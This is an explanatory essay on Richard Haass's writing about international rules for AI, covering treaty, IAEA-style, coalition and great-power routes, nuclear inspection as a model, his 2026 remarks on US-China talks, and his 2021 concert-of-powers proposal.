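# Richard Haass on international rules and institutions for artificial intelligence

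## Richard Haass and what he has said about governing AI

Richard Haass is an American diplomat and foreign policy writer who led the Council on Foreign Relations, a research and membership organisation in New York, for two decades until 2023. He served in the Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush administrations, according to the description of his podcast with the journalist John Ellis, Alternate Shots. He directed policy planning at the State Department from 2001 to 2003, and his Project Syndicate author page, *Richard Haass*, lists two more posts under George W. Bush, as special envoy to Northern Ireland and coordinator for the future of Afghanistan. He is now the Council's president emeritus and a senior counselor at the investment bank Centerview Partners. His Friday newsletter, Home & Away, covers foreign and domestic affairs.

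Haass is not a specialist in artificial intelligence (AI), and his remarks on it are few and mostly short. For decades he has written about how governments that distrust each other can still agree on something useful. He generally prefers small groups of states to universal treaties, and in 2021 he and the political scientist Charles Kupchan proposed a concert of powers, a standing forum in which the strongest states would consult and try to settle differences. Neither idea began as a proposal about AI, and only his own remarks can show whether he applies them to it.

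### Four routes to international rules

The case for international rules is that AI crosses borders easily. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and people anywhere can use or misuse it. Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that a model that makes a terrorist attack easier is a danger whether its developers are in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Governments and researchers have proposed many arrangements in response, most of which are versions or mixtures of four.

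A comprehensive treaty is a binding agreement, open to all states, that sets general rules for AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a demanding one that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could continue without catastrophic risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than humans as a likely cause of human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, considers whether states might prefer to start smaller, for example by letting research continue while making sure they could stop it later. Its drafters advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that waiting will make it much clearer. People who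 favour partial measures have to reject at least one of those judgments or believe a full treaty is so unlikely that partial measures are the only option.

An IAEA-style agency is an international body that would inspect AI development as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested the IAEA as a model in 2023. But people who cite the IAEA don't always have inspectors in mind. Microsoft's *Global Governance* groups it with the international bodies for civil aviation, money laundering and financial stability, because all of them help countries apply common standards or codes of conduct. Governments would find it hard to grant an agency the right to enter data centres, and a body that only writes standards doesn't need it, so "IAEA-style" is best kept for an agency that has that right.

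A coalition of the willing is a group of states that act together on one problem without waiting for the rest. In October 2023, for instance, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI governance to come from several institutions with different memberships, some of them universal and some "narrower, selective, minilateral frameworks". The United Nations already provides a universal forum for discussing AI, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes that forum as advancing. A coalition can move faster than a universal forum because fewer states have to agree. But its rules apply only within its members' borders, so a coalition without China would not cover Chinese developers.

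A great-power understanding is a limited agreement or shared practice between leading powers, often not legally binding. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, without a treaty or inspections, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer's article argues for this kind of cooperation, which he thinks is possible "even without trust or consensus". He takes a position between two groups. One wants full treaties, although Washington and Beijing do not yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious. The other expects nothing from dialogue unless China is desperate. Singer also warns that if the two governments confine themselves to what they can agree on today, they may lock in a policy that the technology soon makes obsolete.

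These routes can be combined. A treaty may create an agency, and two great powers may agree on terms that a wider group later adopts. In practice, the routes differ mainly in how much verification they need, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others comply. A voluntary code can work without verification, but a ban on building certain systems probably can't, since a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued would be worse off than if it had never signed. The need for verification is why the IAEA comes up so often.

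### How the IAEA works

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, draws most of its authority to inspect from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT, in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all its nuclear material, but leaves the technical detail to separate agreements between each country and the agency. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty notes this division but, for clarity, includes best-guess numbers for AI in its own text.

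Each country first declares to the agency its inventory of nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it, then reports changes as material arrives, leaves or is processed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which states also declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts.

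Inspectors then check the declarations by comparing a facility's books with the state's reports, counting and weighing items, and taking samples for analysis. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits, and dust wiped from surfaces can reveal unreported enrichment. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. Where the Additional Protocol applies, inspectors can also visit places outside the usual list, generally at 24 hours' notice.

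When inspectors find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to fix the breach, withdraw technical assistance and suspend the state's privileges as a member. If it finds non-compliance, it also reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can do little more, because binding sanctions are up to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. Inspectors therefore provide evidence and some warning, but the response depends on whether the great powers agree. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The Board reported a breach by North Korea in 1993; the country announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

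Two features of this system suit AI poorly. Inspectors can track plutonium by weighing it, but anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file. The nearest equivalent to nuclear material is the stock of specialised chips on which companies train models, and counting chips doesn't by itself show what their owners run on them. The second problem is political, because the NPT exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from full inspection. These states open only the facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to begin by asking the United States and China for full inspection, which they have never accepted for their nuclear programmes.

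### Haass's record on AI

Haass's closest statements on the subject appear in the notes to two podcast episodes, a newspaper report of a conference talk and a newsletter from June 2026. These sources contain no view of his on a comprehensive AI treaty, an IAEA for AI, a coalition of the willing for AI, or any particular limit that the United States and China should accept. They also contain no reasons for doubting a treaty or an agency. Any such reasons have to come from his general writing on world order, and applying them to AI is the reader's inference.

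For most of the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Haass's public work has been about subjects other than AI. *The President's Inbox Recap*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, covers a conversation he had as he stepped down in 2023, and its first highlight is that the world had become far more dangerous. His Project Syndicate columns from December 2024 to March 2025 deal with diplomacy over Ukraine, the climate, the energy transition and the presidencies of Joe Biden and Jimmy Carter. Later in 2025, the Jamaica Gleaner's *Stories by Richard Haass for Project Syndicate* carried columns on Ukraine and the Middle East. His two articles from March and April 2026 on The Free Press author page *Richard Haass* are about the war with Iran. His writing on inspections, ceasefires and great-power rivalry gave him many chances to discuss AI treaties, but his silence in columns on other topics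 is weak evidence of what he thinks of them.

Haass and Ellis discussed AI in *From Munich to Machine Learning*, an episode of Alternate Shots from February 2026, shortly after that year's Munich Security Conference. According to the episode's notes, they talked about how AI was changing the way companies operate sooner than people had anticipated, and how investors had begun to bet against software firms whose products it threatened. The notes cover AI as an economic subject, and the international part of the conversation concerns Ukraine, Japan and North Korea.

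The 29 May 2026 episode of Alternate Shots, *Pope Leo, AI, and the Knicks*, comes closer to discussing regulation. It was prompted by an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, in which Pope Leo XIV warned against surrendering human judgment to machines. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter calls for more government regulation of the private companies that drive AI development, and for accountability for firms that build or deploy models. The letter contrasts the Tower of Babel, as an image of technological pride, with the biblical story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by assigning each family a section and settling the conflicts between them.

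According to the episode's notes, Haass argued that the debate over AI "is quickly becoming a debate about governance itself". The notes are unsigned publicity, so the wording may be a producer's. They don't define "governance", but the surrounding text is about the concentration of power in Silicon Valley and societies' dependence on systems they neither understand nor control. This suggests that the question was whether companies or elected officials govern within a country. The notes mention US-China competition and the possibility of AI regulation, but include no proposals on either. The "surprising coalition" they describe is a domestic one of populists, evangelicals and labor skeptics, not a coalition of states. The notes are only a paragraph long, and Haass may have gone further on air.

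His clearest statement came two weeks later, on 12 June 2026, when he spoke by video to the Caixin Summit in Hong Kong. A few weeks earlier, Donald Trump had visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era* (Nurmamat, 2026) quotes Haass as calling the US-China relationship one "that needs to be institutionalised and regularised in its diplomatic interactions". He said meetings between senior officials should be routine and stop being "news". He described diplomacy as "another instrument of foreign policy and national security" that governments should use more regularly.

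Haass's comments on AI appear in Nurmamat's summary, not in either of the full sentences she quotes. According to the summary, he said that the two countries should deepen cooperation on emerging technologies such as AI, and that greater transparency is essential to avoid a downturn in relations. There is no reason to doubt the summary, but it doesn't specify what the two sides would disclose, about which systems, or whether either could check the other's claims. Transparency in this sense falls well short of verification, because a government can describe its safety testing to a rival's officials without letting them inspect it.

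Of the four routes, this is closest to a great-power understanding, or to the groundwork for one. Haass asked for regular meetings, which could produce an agreement on AI or merely keep a disagreement from getting worse. One objection is that governments can meet without dealing with AI. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without an AI safety deal, and Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, faults both governments and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action. Haass could fairly reply that a state visit is the opposite of what he recommended, which was for officials to meet so often that the relationship does not depend on any single meeting. This reply is inferred from his Caixin remarks; he did not make it about AI.

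He also limits what he would concede for a meeting with Xi. In *Strait is the Gate*, the Home & Away issue of 26 June, Haass (2026) summarised an article on Taiwan that he had written with David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations. They urged Washington to approve a pending arms sale to the island even if Xi cancelled his September visit in response, which would be "a price well worth paying" if Xi came away understanding that Taiwan was not his for the taking. The issue does not discuss AI rules, but they expect the United States and its allies to respond to an invasion of Taiwan by, at the very minimum, cutting China off from advanced technology and imposing severe sanctions.

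The newsletter is compatible with the Caixin remarks, because someone can want routine talks and still refuse to make concessions on Taiwan to get them. But it affects how much AI cooperation one should expect from diplomacy conducted as he advises. In June 2026 Haass was prepared to lose a meeting between the two leaders over a security commitment he considered more important, and nothing in his statements on AI suggests he would rank an AI agreement above that commitment.

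## Why Haass prefers small groups of states to universal treaties

Haass argued for small groups decades before governments began to negotiate over AI. His 1995 essay *Foreign Policy by Posse* called for coalitions of the willing, usually led by the United States, that would in most cases disband after finishing a narrow task. In 2001, while at the State Department, he called this approach "multilateralism à la carte". He was answering a question from The New York Times about why the Bush administration rejected treaties such as the one that created the International Criminal Court. According to Stewart Patrick's *Multilateralism à la Carte*, he said the White House was not unilateralist, just "choosy".

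His reasons have stayed much the same since. He doesn't lay them out as a formal argument, but together they come to roughly this:

1. Order among states does not arise by itself, so governments have to build it.
2. Many dangers cross borders, and no state can handle them alone.
3. Nearly 200 states seldom agree on anything specific enough to matter.
4. Partial action is usually better than none.
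5. So the states that are able and willing should act first, and others can join later.

"Order will not just emerge," Haass (2008) wrote in *The Age of Nonpolarity*, because systems with many actors drift toward disorder unless something intervenes. The comparison to entropy in physics is only a metaphor, and states do keep some rules without much pressure, as Haass accepts. In *The State of Global Governance in the Era of COVID-19*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion from about May 2021, he said that global rules had historically worked best in technical fields such as aviation, where everyone gains if air traffic controllers speak a common language. His claim that order does not emerge by itself is therefore most plausible where governments' interests conflict.

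Haass prefers small groups mainly because universal agreement is difficult, for which he gives two reasons. The first is that a few governments are easier to organise than dozens. The second is that the major powers disagree. In *What international community?*, Haass (2013) wrote that they did not agree on the rules that should govern the world or the penalties for breaking them, and that no amount of UN reform would change this. A smaller group is easier to organise, but it avoids this disagreement only if the organisers leave out the states that disagree.

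This distinction matters for AI, although Haass has not applied it there. An agreement on frontier AI could begin with just the United States and China, but meeting in a small group does not by itself reduce their rivalry.

### Messy multilateralism

Haass's best-known argument for small groups is a 2010 Financial Times essay, which Gulf News reprinted as *The case for messy multilateralism*. He wrote it soon after the Copenhagen climate conference, where 193 governments had failed to reach a binding and comprehensive accord. His other examples were the Doha round of trade talks, which had stalled after nearly a decade, and the UN General Assembly, whose rule of one vote per country he called "a prescription for doing nothing". Haass and Gwertzman had discussed the Copenhagen conference three months before it took place, in *The New 'Informal' Multilateral Era*. Haass advised starting work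 on a "plan B" because, he said, neither the US Senate nor developing countries would accept meaningful limits on emissions.

In the essay, Haass distinguishes four alternatives to the universal treaty. Elite multilateralism gathers the most powerful states, as in the G20 or the Major Economies Forum on climate. Regional multilateralism includes the trade pacts that neighbours sign when global talks stall. Functional multilateralism relies on coalitions of the "willing and relevant" to address one part of a problem, such as deforestation, which he said accounted for a fifth of the world's carbon output. In informal multilateralism, governments forgo a treaty, which their parliaments would have to ratify, and each carry out agreed measures as best they can. He expected this mostly in finance, for example in rules on how much capital banks must hold.

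Not all of Haass's proposals involve small groups. His proposed deforestation pact was global and modest only in its subject. In 2008 he had recommended accords with "fewer parties and narrower goals", but these are separate choices. A government that accepts his diagnosis could still invite every country to agree on a single issue.

Haass concedes that the alternatives to a formal global accord are less inclusive, less comprehensive and less predictable. Regional trade pacts can slow trade by discriminating against outsiders, although he thinks some expansion of trade is better than none. His tone was harsher by the end of 2022, when he wrote in *Ten Lessons from the Return of History* that "all-or-nothing multilateralism will mostly result in nothing" (Haass, 2022).

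### Sovereign obligation

Small groups of states still need some idea of what to ask of other states. Haass (2016) proposed "sovereign obligation" in "World Order 2.0", a Foreign Affairs essay, and developed the idea in his 2017 book *A World in Disarray*. It means what a state owes other states because its actions at home affect them. Meirowitz (2017), in a review of the book, presents it as a supplement to respect for sovereignty and borders, not a replacement.

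Haass contrasts sovereign obligation with the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that a government has duties to its own citizens which other states may enforce, by military intervention if necessary. A government violates the responsibility to protect if it massacres its own people, and violates a sovereign obligation if it lets hackers attack a neighbour's power grid from its soil. Sovereign obligation should be easier for governments like China's to accept because it does not give outsiders a general right to judge how they rule.

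Haass thought states would have to agree on the list of obligations voluntarily, which might take decades, and he did not expect a world body to draw it up. In his view, the United States should first decide which obligations it would accept itself, because it looks hypocritical when, for example, it criticises China under a law-of-the-sea convention that Congress has refused to ratify. It would then hold most of its early consultations informally with other major powers, including China, Russia and India. He thought it was too early to use even the G20 or the Security Council.

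This is awkward because every state would have obligations, but a handful would hold most of the early conversations that shape them. Haass partly answers this by insisting that other states must help develop the concept rather than receive a finished blueprint from the United States. He doesn't explain how a small state would get its objections heard.

### Rules for cyberspace

Cyberspace is probably the closest parallel to AI in Haass's earlier work, since it also involves fast-moving technology, civilian and military uses, and a large role for private companies. In "World Order 2.0" he wanted arrangements to encourage benign uses and discourage malign ones. Ideally they would preserve a single global network, limit governments' power to block information, ban commercial espionage and intellectual property theft, and restrict disruptive attacks in peacetime. He would allow exceptions for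 cyberattacks against terrorists and nuclear proliferators, which the likely targets would presumably resist.

Haass also wanted governments to stop and punish anyone who carried out prohibited attacks from their territory. Victims often can't tell whether a hacker works for a state, but under this rule the host government would have to act either way. The victim would still have to know which country the attack came from, and Haass noted in *Why The World Needs To Police The Growing Anarchy Of Cyberspace* (2017) that attackers can often disguise themselves. In a shorter version of his proposal in the Taipei Times (2017), governments that broke the rules would face sanctions or retaliation, which also depend on identifying the culprit.

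Haass thought nuclear weapons were easier to manage than cyberweapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials, advanced manufacturing and space. Most governments need outside help to do it, and others can often see the signs. A few talented people with an internet connection can carry out a cyberattack. The civilian economy also depends far more on the internet than on nuclear energy, so restricting the spread of the technology behind cyberattacks is almost impossible.

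Even so, he regarded the nuclear record as mixed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but governments that oppose proliferation often disagree about how to respond when it happens. In 2013 he called the IAEA's inspection regime a "gentlemen's agreement" because inspectors see only the facilities that governments disclose. That description is too strong for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol. The nuclear case also complicates his general argument for small groups, because the system he credits with keeping the number of nuclear states low includes the NPT, a nearly universal treaty.

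Haass praised the voluntary 2015 Paris climate agreement, in which each government sets its own target toward a shared goal, as a step toward sovereign obligation. In *The dangerous decade*, Haass (2022) was much less hopeful. He complained that countries faced no penalty for setting low targets or missing them, and he expected more progress on emissions from technology than from diplomacy. A voluntary agreement had been easier to reach than a binding one, but by his account it did not change behaviour enough.

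His hopes for cyberspace also went unmet. In the 2021 discussion he said it was probably the field with the widest gap between technology and regulation, and he blamed a lack of ideas as well as a lack of political will. He said few people understood both the technology and international relations. By the end of 2022 he thought something close to a "splinternet" of separate national networks had arrived, which left little of his first aim. Coalitions have done some of the work he had in mind. In April 2022 more than sixty countries endorsed a declaration on an open internet, but China and Russia did not.

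Haass briefly made the link to AI himself at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Daughters and Sons Guest Event* in 2023. He asked how to build a "regime" that would promote the good sides of new technologies such as AI and rein in the bad, which is close to his formula for cyberspace. He also dismissed a six-month pause because rivals would keep going.

Anything more detailed is inference. Applying Haass's rule about territory to AI, for instance, would require the US and Chinese governments each to stop people in their countries from using AI to attack others. The rule would work less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer's government can't police their use once copies spread abroad. An obligation would therefore have to cover the decision to release the model.

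### How the pandemic affected his view

Global health had been Haass's best example of sovereign obligation. In 2016 he called the idea "already well advanced" in that field, since countries were supposed to detect outbreaks, report them and respond, but COVID-19 weakened the example. In his September 2020 column *The UN's Unhappy Birthday*, Haass wrote that China had blocked any significant role for the Security Council and that the World Health Organization (WHO) had deferred to China early on. The United States had then weakened the WHO further by deciding to withdraw. He concluded that most global governance would have to come from coalitions of the "relevant, willing, and able" outside the UN.

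The pandemic seems to have strengthened this view more than changed it, since he had said similar things for years. But in the 2021 discussion he emphasized what happens inside countries more. He wanted every country to have an equivalent of the US Centers for Disease Control, along with shared stocks of supplies and greater capacity to make vaccines. He also proposed an independent body that could warn of an outbreak without the host government's permission. Countries that refused scrutiny would face immediate consequences, such as sanctions or a warning against all travel there.

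This proposal is hard to reconcile with a preference for small groups. An outbreak can begin anywhere, so the alarm body would need access to nearly every country, including those least likely to grant it. A coalition could impose the travel warning on its own, but it could not make a government open its laboratories. Haass nevertheless thought the prospects for universal arrangements were extremely bad and advised building cooperation from the bottom up. In a 2025 column in the Taipei Times, he stood by his 2020 conclusion about working outside the UN.

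### Objections to coalitions

Coalitions may act quickly, but they can't deter anyone before they exist. Haass made this point in *Foreign Policy by Posse*, noting that Saddam Hussein allowed months to assemble a response after he invaded Kuwait, and that not every adversary would. He answers that a useful coalition can become more permanent, as the G7 did.

He also admitted that coalitions depend on a leader, and compared one without American leadership to a posse without a strong sheriff. This dependence has become a bigger problem for his approach, since by 2025 he was writing that Washington no longer supported multilateral efforts on health, trade or climate. In 2017 he had allowed that other major powers might lead if the United States would not, but he considered this second best. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, goes further, arguing that alternatives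 to the major powers must play a larger role whether the aim is to preserve the existing order or transform it.

Haass accepts that small groups may lack legitimacy but thinks they can lead to broader agreements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, by contrast, told the General Assembly in 2022 that "no major global challenge can be solved by a coalition of the willing". There is evidence for Haass's view. In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment paper, Patrick points out that the International Monetary Fund adopted money-laundering standards that a smaller coalition had developed, and that the Security Council wrote them into resolutions. Patrick also warns that new groups can weaken existing institutions and let governments choose whichever forum suits them. Haass thought in 2010 that it was too soon to assess bodies such as the Major Economies Forum, but Patrick judges that forum's achievements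 negligible.

The 1990–91 Gulf War coalition, which Haass treated in 1995 as a model, is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because it had the UN's backing and the cooperation of China and the Soviet Union. In his 2020 column, he called the war an exception that would be hard to repeat, because relations among the major powers had been unusually good and the goal was limited. When the Security Council refused to authorise the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States went ahead with the diplomatic support of 49 countries, but their support did not settle the dispute over the invasion's legitimacy.

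The most serious difficulty for AI is that a state with a dangerous capability may stay out of the group. Haass described this problem in 1995 when he discussed supplier groups, whose members agree not to sell weapons technology to certain countries. He wrote that these groups work like cartels and that their success depends partly on whether outsiders can supply the same goods. An AI coalition without China would have the same weakness, although this is an inference from his argument about supplier groups.

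Haass's answer is to reward states that join and penalise those that stay out. In 2021 he suggested that the United States and its Asian trading partners could require China to meet labour and climate standards in return for access to their markets. He also mentioned green technology on affordable terms, public shaming and carbon taxes. This approach could work when a government mainly wants trade, but it is less convincing when a government considers the capability at issue vital to its security. Much of the evidence against it comes from Haass himself, who wrote in 2016 that determined states had acquired nuclear weapons despite international opposition, and in 2022 that sanctions rarely produce meaningful changes in behaviour.

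Haass is also inconsistent about which states to invite. In *The dangerous decade* he recommended partnerships of like-minded states, which may leave out the country that matters most. Yet in 2021 he had said that most global problems would require the participation of non-democracies, as part of his case for the concert of powers that he and Kupchan had just proposed.

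## The 2021 proposal for a new concert of powers

A concert of powers would invite the strongest states, whatever their form of government. In *The New Concert of Powers*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Haass and Kupchan (2021) argued that the Western-led order could no longer keep the world stable and that a "steering group" of major powers should take over part of the job. They wrote that a concert "wins not because of its perfection but rather by default", because they thought every alternative was ineffective, unworkable or out of reach.

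### The nineteenth-century model

The Concert of Europe was a loose arrangement among Britain, France, Russia, Prussia and Austria that began in 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars. Its members agreed to uphold the borders drawn at the Congress of Vienna and to settle their disputes by consulting each other. It had no constitution or court and rested more on good faith than on contract. When liberals revolted in Naples in 1820, for example, Britain opposed Austria's plan to intervene. It eventually agreed, provided that Austria gave assurances that it was not trying to upset the territorial settlement. Britain itself took no part. The arrangement weakened after the revolutions of 1848, and in 1853 its members went back to war with each other in Crimea.

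How long the Concert of Europe worked is disputed. A survey of the scholarship for RAND, an American research organisation, found historians divided on nearly everything about the Concert, including what it was. Haass's own figures vary. In a 2018 essay, republished by Al Majalla as *How a World Order Ends*, he dated the Vienna order from 1815 to the First World War, while allowing that it often failed to enforce its rules. *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, a short version of the 2021 proposal published by Project Syndicate, credits the Concert with half a century of peace, although the Crimean War began in 1853, only 38 years after 1815. The 38-year span is safer to argue from, because that war set Britain and France against Russia.

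### How the new concert would work

The members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together accounted for roughly 70 percent of both world economic output and world military spending. Haass and Kupchan wanted a group powerful enough to matter but small enough to avoid becoming an "unwieldy talk shop". They gave Europe a single seat because its influence depends on its states' combined resources. Germany's defence budget was around $40 billion, while the EU's combined total was close to $300 billion. Russia's economy was not among the ten largest, but they included it as a major nuclear power whose relations with the other members would do much to shape the century. Britain, which had left the EU, would have no seat.

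Each member would send a permanent representative, at least equal in rank to its UN ambassador, to a headquarters outside the six members' territory, perhaps in Geneva or Singapore. A small secretariat would support them, and the chair would rotate every year. Leaders would meet regularly and at short notice in a crisis. The African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Organization of American States would keep permanent delegations at the headquarters. They could help shape the agenda but would join members' meetings only when the subject concerned their regions. Haass and Kupchan admit that this reinforces inequality among states, and say they are deliberately giving up broad representation to get results.

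The concert would be a consultative body with no formal votes, vetoes or binding obligations. Its members would seek consensus in private negotiations. A member that disliked a plan could stay out of it without blocking it, as Britain did over Naples. Members could still act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake. If one of them broke with a consensus, the others would coordinate a response. Existing bodies would carry out what the members agreed, with the UN handling peacekeeping, the International Monetary Fund emergency credit and the World Health Organization public health.

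Haass and Kupchan wanted the concert to supplement the UN rather than replace it. They complained that the Security Council encourages public grandstanding and that vetoes often paralyse it. But the concert would leave decisions to existing bodies, so the veto would still apply to anything that needs the Council's authority. If the concert's six members agreed on sanctions that every UN member had to obey, they would still need a Council resolution, which Britain or France could veto even though neither would have its own seat in the concert. Settling disagreements in the concert beforehand could reduce the risk of a veto but not eliminate it.

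Members of the concert would reject the use of force to redraw borders or topple governments, except where there was an international consensus, and they would agree to disagree about democracy. But they would also discuss whether states that commit genocide, sponsor terrorists or destroy rainforests should lose some of the protection that sovereignty gives them. National policies with harmful effects abroad would become "the concert's business". This is close to Haass's idea of sovereign obligation, which he had wanted major powers to develop through informal consultations. The concert would give those consultations a permanent forum.

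### How a concert differs from a coalition of the willing

A concert includes rivals because they are powerful, and its founders expect them to disagree, whereas a coalition of the willing includes states because they agree on what to do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending US Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) lists capability as the main virtue of a concert, flexibility as that of a coalition, and solidarity as that of a club of established democracies. The like-minded partnerships that Haass recommended in 2022 are closer to a club.

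Haass and Kupchan also want the concert to be permanent, unlike the temporary groups that governments form as needed, such as the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme or the group that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They argue that daily contact builds personal relationships and peer pressure, and that a permanent staff can develop expertise in subjects such as cybersecurity. The posse Haass described in his 1995 essay, by contrast, was temporary.

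The two forms can work together, since members of a concert may still act through coalitions. A coalition can agree on a good rule but fail to include the state it most needs, while a concert includes that state but may do no more than record its objections.

### Where AI would fit

Haass and Kupchan mention artificial intelligence once. They write that the concert's agenda would include "rules of the road for managing technological innovation", and AI comes last in a list of examples that also includes cybersecurity, 5G networks, social media and virtual currencies. They say such matters "often fall between the institutional cracks" and that the concert could provide "a useful vehicle for international oversight". The Project Syndicate version mentions "forging norms in cyberspace" but not AI.

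Haass and Kupchan argue that the great powers should discuss rules for AI in a standing forum, but they don't propose any particular rule. They wrote twenty months before the release of ChatGPT. They probably use "oversight" to mean political attention, because their concert has no inspectors.

The rest of the design can be applied to a question about frontier AI. Suppose the United States wanted all developers to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that could. Haass and Kupchan do not discuss this case, but under their procedures it would go roughly like this:

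1. The American representative raises the matter, and the secretariat prepares a technical paper. Members invite AI companies to contribute, much as the essay suggests inviting Google to discussions of digital governance.
2. The six representatives negotiate in private. China might ask for looser controls on chip exports in return, and India might want easier terms for its own developers.
3. If they reach a consensus, their leaders endorse a common testing standard at a summit. It is not legally binding.
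4. The members pass the standard to other bodies, or to their own regulators, to put into effect.
5. If a member later ignores the standard, the others coordinate a response.

The concert would find it harder to hand over work on AI than on emergency credit or disease, because no international body has the right to inspect AI developers. Its members would have to trust each other's regulators or negotiate a new agency, which would face the same problems as an IAEA-style agency. A coordinated response to a breach also depends on someone detecting it, and the concert has no means of verification.

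Allowing members to opt out helps keep a concert together when they disagree about intervention, but it could also remove most of the value of an agreement on AI. Austria could suppress the revolt in Naples without Britain, but if China opted out of a testing standard, the other members' companies would bear a cost that their main competitors avoided.

A country's general power is also only a rough guide to its power over AI. Russia would have a seat, while Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the world's most advanced chips, would not. The members could invite them to particular meetings, but China would almost certainly object to inviting Taiwan. Limits on frontier AI might be simpler to negotiate between Washington and Beijing alone. Haass and Kupchan rejected a joint US-Chinese directorate as the basis of world order, partly because much of the world would remain outside its control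 and partly because it implied dividing the world into spheres of influence. Those objections apply less to a narrow agreement on AI, a field the two countries lead.

The concert looks more useful for emergencies. Haass and Kupchan argue that a standing body might have helped contain COVID-19, because critical information came out of China too slowly and G7 leaders did not hold a video call about the disease until mid-March 2020. If an AI system caused damage in several countries, representatives who already met every day could exchange information within hours, without needing inspection rights. This part of the design is the closest to the routine US-China contact that Haass recommended at the Caixin Summit.

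### Patrick's criticism

Stewart Patrick, who worked for Haass at the Council on Foreign Relations when the essay appeared, publicly disagreed with it. In *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*, he granted that the argument might seem compelling at first. But he argued that its nostalgia for the nineteenth century was misplaced, that the concert "would not cure what ails global governance", and that it could create more problems than it solved.

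Haass and Kupchan answer the charge of nostalgia by arguing that the two periods are alike in the important respects. Power is again spread among several states with opposed political systems, and in the nineteenth century Britain and France managed to work with three absolute monarchies. Cliffe (2021), in *Why we need a new global concert of powers*, supports the proposal but is more doubtful about the parallel. He points out that the members of the old Concert were broadly content with the status quo, had all been through a terrible war and could expand in distant colonies. Britain and Russia, its strongest members, were only partly involved in the disputes they managed, whereas the United States and China are at the centre of today's disputes and are each other's main competitors in AI.

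Haass himself gave the sceptics some support in November 2021, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Centennial Speaker Series Session 9 Future World Order* that many of the reasons the order built after 1945 had worked "no longer exist or cannot be replicated". The same could be said of the order established in 1815. Aspenia Online, an international affairs site, suggests that the conditions for great-power cooperation arguably existed at the end of the Cold War, under George H. W. Bush, but disappeared when Bush lost the 1992 election and the Soviet Union fell into chaos.

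A concert would give governments a place to talk, which helps if that is mostly what they lack but helps much less if their interests conflict, as Haass thought in 2013. He and Kupchan concede that bringing the powers together "hardly ensures a consensus among them" and claim only that regular talks would make surprises less common and conflicts easier to manage. They also suggest that a concert founded after the Cold War might have averted the civil wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, or made them less bloody. Nobody can test that, and it could have happened only if the members had wanted to stop those wars.

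Haass and Kupchan concede Patrick's charge about new problems most readily. They expect that the G7 might wither, and that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey would resent losing influence if the G20 withered too. They answer that excluded states would still have the UN and their regional delegations, and that the members could admit others by consensus. They say less about alliances. An essay on the Serbian site Peščanik objects that they never explain what would happen to NATO or to the American security pact with Japan. It also objects that the United States, the EU and Japan would together far outmatch the other three members. Haass and Kupchan could reply that the concert would not vote, so no bloc could outvote the others. China might still see little point in joining a forum where half the members coordinate beforehand.

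### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Haass and Kupchan assumed that no member of the concert would be intent on conquest. They called Russia's land grabs in Georgia and Ukraine "worrying developments" but judged, eleven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that neither Russia nor China was yet committed to large-scale expansion.

Under the proposal, if a member routinely threatened the interests of the others, they would expel it and rally against it. But a body that takes no votes has no obvious way to expel anyone, and it is doubtful that the other five members would have agreed to expel Russia for invading Ukraine. China and India abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion in March 2022.

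The essay also expresses the hope that aggression would become less likely if members could make their "redlines" clear to each other. The events before Russia's invasion of Ukraine count against this. Russia published its demands about NATO in December 2021, American and Russian officials discussed them in Geneva in January, and the war began in February. A defender of the concert could fairly say that it was supposed to replace hurried meetings like these, but it is hard to see what even daily meetings would have offered a government that had decided to take its neighbour's territory.

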